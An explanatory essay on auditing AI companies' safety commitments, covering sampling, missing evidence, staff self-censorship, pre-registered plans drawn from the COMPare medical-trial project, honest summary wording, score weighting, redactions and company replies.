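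Publishing can also have drawbacks, which give companies with good results another reason to stay silent. Wang and colleagues mention that details of how a company protects its model weights might help a thief, and that a company may lack the authority to reveal what it has shared with a government. But they think most companies could publish somewhat more without harming their security or profits.

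An auditor's private request is much closer to Milgrom's case. Confidentiality removes most of the drawbacks of disclosure, and the auditor can ask for a record that must exist if the company did what it promised. Dye's innocent explanation doesn't help the company much here. If it promised to test a model and says it has no results, it may be telling the truth, but then it probably broke the promise.

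Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as auditors do in other fields, with a fair process for settling disagreements. The auditor can turn this into rules before seeing any evidence:

- If the company promised to publish something by a certain date and did not, the commitment is broken.
- If keeping the promise would have left a record, and the company neither produces it nor gives an adequate reason, the auditor may conclude that the commitment is broken, but must state that this is an inference.
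- In all other cases without evidence, the commitment is not determinable.

The last rule would apply to a log that a company deleted under its normal schedule before anyone planned an audit. If the company deleted the log after the auditor asked for it, the second rule would apply.

### What staff leave out

Employees can also select evidence by censoring themselves, a risk that Homewood and colleagues warn about. They may fear for their jobs, want to protect a colleague, or be unsure what the confidentiality rules allow. When an employee reports no problem, the auditor can't tell from that answer alone whether the employee saw none or is afraid to mention one.

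Suppose 12 people worked on the tests for a release, and three of them know that the last test finished after the model was already public. If the company picks four people for interview, it can avoid all three. If the auditor picks four at random, the chance of interviewing at least one of the three is 75 per cent. But if self-censorship means that each of the three would mention the late test only half the time, the chance of hearing about it falls to 43 per cent.

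The auditor can reduce this loss by asking about facts instead of opinions. "When did the last test finish?" is easier to answer than "Did the company break its promise?", and the answer is easier to check. Asking everyone the same questions also makes it harder for managers to work out who revealed what. The company's liaison should not be in the room. If the auditor later finds a late test in the logs that no interviewee mentioned, the auditor should also give less weight to the interviewees' reassurances on other subjects.

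Some people will speak only through a protected channel. Brundage and colleagues recommend such channels, along with rewards for whistleblowers, at the highest levels of assurance to guard against selective disclosure. But a confidential channel costs little, so less ambitious audits can have one too. The auditor, not the company, should run it and keep it open after the interviews end, since people often decide to speak only once they have seen how the auditor treats others.

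A tip needs corroboration, and following it up carelessly can expose the person who sent it. If an employee reports that the company skipped the tests for one release, and the auditor immediately asks for that release's logs, managers may guess who reported it. The auditor can instead request logs for a dozen releases, including that one. As with nominated commitments, the auditor reports a breach found this way separately from the results of the random draw.

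## Reporting the result so that omissions are visible

Larkmoor's published summary left out one broken pledge and six unchecked ones. A table with one row for each of the ten pledges would have made these omissions visible.

### What the report should contain

Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to give its scope, its level of assurance, its conclusions and the reasoning behind them. They also want it to list whatever the auditor left out and why, for example because time ran out or the company refused access. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry ministry, adds that evaluators should disclose conflicts of interest. For an audit of commitments, the report should contain:

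- the complete, dated commitment list, with the promises the company withdrew and those too vague to check;
- how the auditor chose what to check, and the name or role of anyone who nominated, excluded or objected to a commitment;
- a verdict on each commitment checked, and the kind of evidence behind it;
- the commitments the auditor did not check;
- the commitments that proved not determinable, and which records would have settled them;
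- every change from the published plan, with its date and reason;
- the number of findings withheld, at whose request and on what grounds;
- who paid for the audit, and any other financial ties.

Audit reports should list unchecked commitments separately from those that were not determinable. The reader learns nothing about the company's conduct in either case, but a commitment usually goes unchecked because of the auditor's budget and is often not determinable because of the company's records. If six of a company's seven commitments on model weights are not determinable, readers should know that.

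The report also needs to say when its findings expire, because a finding about last year's pre-release tests doesn't cover the model a company releases next week. Brundage and colleagues suggest attaching conditions to each finding, so that the finding lapses when the conditions no longer hold.

### Publishing the plan first

Readers can spot a change of plan only if the auditor published the plan beforehand. The plan should include the list of commitments, the rules for sampling from it, the evidence each verdict requires, how the auditor will treat missing evidence, and which results will appear in the summary. An auditor who hasn't chosen the summary results in advance can calculate a dozen figures and lead with the most striking.

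Medical researchers have long dealt with this problem. A trial may measure deaths, pain, days in hospital and many other outcomes, and researchers who choose what to report after seeing the data can pick whichever improved. Many countries therefore require them to register the outcomes they plan to measure in a public, time-stamped database before the trial starts. Under the CONSORT guidelines, which 585 journals endorse, researchers should report every planned outcome and disclose and explain any changes.

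*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked whether five leading medical journals reported trial outcomes as the CONSORT guidelines require. All five were listed as CONSORT endorsers, so the project was in effect an audit of a voluntary commitment. The team included all 67 trials the journals published over six weeks in late 2015, which ruled out picking the worst examples. For each trial, they looked for a list of outcomes dated before the trial began, in the protocol if possible and otherwise in a registry, and compared it with the published article. A second researcher verified the work and a senior academic repeated it. The team counted any openly declared change to the outcomes as correct reporting, whatever the reason.

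The articles correctly reported 76 per cent of the 97 planned primary outcomes (the main ones a trial sets out to measure) and 55 per cent of the 818 secondary outcomes. They also contained 365 new outcomes that the authors had not declared as new, more than five per trial. Of the 67 trials, 58 had discrepancies that needed correcting.

The team sent the journals a letter about each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected all 31 letters they received. *The Lancet* published 16 of 20, after an average of 150 days. The *BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine*, which had far fewer trials in the study, published all seven of theirs online.

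Editors at the *New England Journal* replied that they had never required authors to comply with CONSORT and did not have space for every outcome, yet the journal's 22 trials included 63 undeclared new outcomes. They added that any interested reader could compare an article with its registration. This is true, but the comparison took Goldacre and colleagues between one and seven hours per trial. The *Annals* editors objected that plans sometimes prove wrong, and that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". Their point about plans is reasonable, but under CONSORT researchers can change their plans as long as they declare the changes.

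A companion paper by Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) analyses the replies that twenty teams of trial researchers wrote to the published letters. Some thought it was enough to fix the outcomes before anyone analysed the data, even if the trial had already started. Others argued that they had not meant to manipulate anything, or that the changes did not affect the main result. One team had a good reason for a change that its article did not mention. It had separated survivors' time in hospital from the time to death, because a difference in death rates would have distorted a combined figure.

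Goldacre and colleagues conclude that nearly all these replies contained inaccurate or problematic statements. They were a party to the dispute, but readers can check their work because the team published its coding sheet for every trial. Critics who went through the sheets found two errors among 756 discrepancies. Goldacre and colleagues also declared their own changes of plan, including two measures they added at the end of the study.

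### What registration can and cannot prevent

Registration made the COMPare project possible, because without dated lists of planned outcomes nobody could have shown that one was missing. But registration did not stop researchers from switching outcomes or make editors check for it. The project found at least one unreported primary outcome in 19 per cent of trials. In an earlier review of 27 similar studies, the median study found a discrepancy in primary outcomes in 31 per cent of trials. The two figures measure slightly different things, and Goldacre and colleagues see little evidence of a strong improvement over time.

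A register also works badly if there are several versions of the plan. For one trial, the team found three conflicting sets of outcomes from the same period, in two registries and a protocol. The researchers could have matched their article to whichever set suited them. An auditor should publish a single protocol in a place that keeps every earlier version. The final report should include a table of what the auditor planned, what they did, and why the two differ, so that readers don't have to spend hours comparing them.

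Registering an audit plan in advance does not correct flaws in the plan. An auditor could register a plan to check the ten promises that a company finds easiest to keep, follow it exactly, and still produce a misleading figure. Registration also does not show whether the auditor's verdicts are right.

### Two summaries of one audit

Suppose a company had 40 applicable commitments last year. An auditor checked 12 of them, eight that the company proposed and four that the host of a summit considered important. The company kept nine and broke one, and two were not determinable. The company's press release reads:

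> An independent audit has found that the company kept 90 per cent of its AI safety commitments.

The auditor's own summary could read:

> The auditor checked 12 of the company's 40 commitments. The company chose eight of the 12, and the summit's host chose the other four. The company kept nine and broke one, its promise to test every new model before release. The auditor could not determine from the evidence whether the company kept the other two. The auditor did not check the remaining 28, which include all five on protecting model weights. These results are not an estimate of how many of the 40 the company kept.

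The company reached 90 per cent by dropping the two unsettled commitments and dividing nine by ten. Most readers would take the figure to mean that it kept 36 of its 40 commitments, but the audit is consistent with any number from nine to 39. The press release also omits which promise the company broke, which is probably the most useful thing the auditor learned.

A caveat further down the page may not help much. The PCAOB, the American regulator that inspects accounting firms' audits, generally selects them partly by risk and partly at random. Its *Non-Affiliated Firms Inspection Data* warns that the selected audits are not representative, that results are not necessarily comparable between years or firms, and that the reports are not meant as overall ratings. Yet according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), the share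 of inspected audits with serious deficiencies is the most widely used measure of a firm's performance. The article itself compares that share across years and firms, since there are few other objective measures.

In Bloomberg Tax's *Audit Quality Is More Complex Than One Board’s Inspection Data*, a former auditor objects to judging the profession by the same figure, the roughly 40 per cent of inspected 2022 audits that contained an error. The author clearly sympathises with auditors, but inspectors who seek out problem audits will probably find more errors than there are in the average audit.

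The caveat about who chose the sample is safest in the same phrase as the result. For example, "nine of the 12 commitments that the company and the summit's host chose" is hard to quote without revealing who chose them. Auditors can word the result of any prioritised sample this way.

An auditor who checked everything can claim more:

> The list of 1 March contains 43 commitments, of which 40 applied during the year. The auditor checked all 40. The company kept 24 and broke 11, and the evidence was inconclusive for the other five. The company therefore kept between 60 and 72.5 per cent of the 40.

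For a probability sample, the wording has to separate what the auditor found from what the auditor estimates. For the earlier example with eight grave commitments, it could be:

> The auditor checked all eight commitments whose breach could cause the gravest harm and found that the company had kept four. The auditor also checked eight of the other 32, drawn by public lottery, and found that the company had kept six. The auditor estimates that the company kept about 70 per cent of all 40 commitments, with a 95 per cent range of 42.5 to 85 per cent.

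If an auditor finds no breaches, the summary needs a sentence saying that this does not establish full compliance. PCAOB's *2026 inspections procedures* warn readers not to take an inspection report as assurance that a firm's work has no deficiencies beyond those the report describes. Likewise, an auditor can safely write "the auditor found no breaches among the ten commitments checked", but not "the company is in full compliance".

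### One score or several

A single score is easy to remember and compare, and it gives a company that ranks fifth a reason to improve. But good results on minor promises can offset failures on serious ones.

This would have happened in the COMPare project if Goldacre and colleagues had combined primary and secondary outcomes. The *New England Journal* correctly reported 27 of 28 primary outcomes, but only 190 of 404 secondary ones. The *BMJ*, with just three trials, correctly reported one of four primary outcomes and 26 of 36 secondary ones. Pooling the outcomes gives the *BMJ* 68 per cent and the *New England Journal* 50, although the *New England Journal* did far better on the primary outcomes, which matter most.

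Weights can correct for this, but someone has to choose them. Suppose two companies have each made 40 commitments, eight of them high-stakes. Company A kept all eight high-stakes commitments and 20 of the other 32, while Company B kept four high-stakes commitments and 28 of the other 32.

| How much a grave commitment counts | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| The same as any other | 70% | 80% |
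| Twice as much | 75% | 75% |
| Three times as much | 79% | 71% |

Whoever sets the weight decides which company comes first. Scoring every commitment equally is also a choice, because it sets the weight at one. Readers would not learn from any weight in the table that Company B broke four promises whose breach could lead to deaths.

The report should therefore begin with the grave commitments and name each one the company broke. It should then give the number of commitments kept, broken and not determinable in each subject, such as security or public reporting. An overall rate can follow if the auditor checked the whole list or drew a probability sample, with the weights stated beside it. The auditor should give no overall rate for a prioritised sample. Some journalists will calculate one anyway, which is another reason to print the number of unchecked commitments next to the verdicts.

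When results are reported separately, a company can still advertise its best subject and ignore the rest. To address this, the contract can require the company to link to the full table whenever it quotes a result.

### Redactions and the company's reply

Some evidence should stay secret. ISED lists three kinds of material that evaluators may need to withhold: datasets with dangerous content, techniques for getting around a model's safeguards, and test questions that could end up in a later model's training data. When evaluators can't release a dataset, ISED wants them to describe how they built and validated it.

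Information that would help an attacker is often only the evidence for a verdict, and the auditor can usually publish the verdict without it. Readers can learn that a company failed to restrict access to its model weights without learning which server was open. If even the verdict would help an attacker, the auditor can withhold it until a stated date.

The report should then count what is missing. An auditor who checked 16 commitments might publish this:

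| Reason for withholding | Evidence withheld, verdict published | Verdict withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Security | 4 | 1 |
| Trade secrets | 2 | 0 |
| Legal privilege | 0 | 1 |

Readers now know that two of the 16 verdicts are missing and can work out the best and worst cases. Homewood and colleagues warn that people may suspect a company of using redactions to hide unfavourable findings. The auditor can address this by stating how many of the withheld verdicts were breaches. If a category has only one withheld verdict, a count for that category could reveal it, so the auditor should give a single total for all categories.

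Brundage and colleagues would send disputes about redactions to arbitration. They suggest that the company could publish a summary with the auditor's statement that it is fair. Homewood and colleagues mention that the reviewer could write the summary instead, as often happens in finance. This seems better, because an auditor might hesitate to reject a company's summary that is accurate but slightly too favorable. More detailed versions can go to the board or to a government, as long as the public version says who has them.

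Brundage and colleagues want a company to be able to respond to a draft report by correcting errors, supplying evidence the auditor missed and responding to preliminary conclusions. They also want a record of what the company said. Suppose a draft report states that a company tested three of its five new models, and the company then produces genuine logs for a fourth. The auditor changes "three" to "four" and records the old text, the new evidence and the date. The company has still broken its promise to test all five. Without such a record, outsiders could not tell whether the auditor had corrected an error or given in to pressure.

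If the company disputes an interpretation, for example by arguing that a new mode is not a new model, the auditor should consider the argument and, if unpersuaded, print it beside the verdict with a short answer. The auditor should publish this exchange, because a company that controlled it could give itself the last word. For example, *Annals of Internal Medicine* printed an unsigned 850-word critique of the COMPare project and declined to print the team's response.

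### Reading someone else's audit

A journalist or official can test most audits with a few questions:

- Is there a complete list of commitments, and who wrote it? Without one, a percentage has no clear meaning.
- Who chose the commitments to check, and could the company refuse any?
- How many did the auditor leave unchecked, and is a whole subject missing?
- How many were not determinable, and did the auditor count them as kept, count them as broken or leave them out?
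- Which grave promises did the company break? Look for these before reading the average.
- Did the auditor publish a plan beforehand, and does the report list every change from it?
- What did the company remove, and did it have to approve the text?
- Who paid the auditor, and does the auditor want more work from the same company?
- Is the headline still impressive when rewritten as "the company kept X of the Y commitments that Z chose"?
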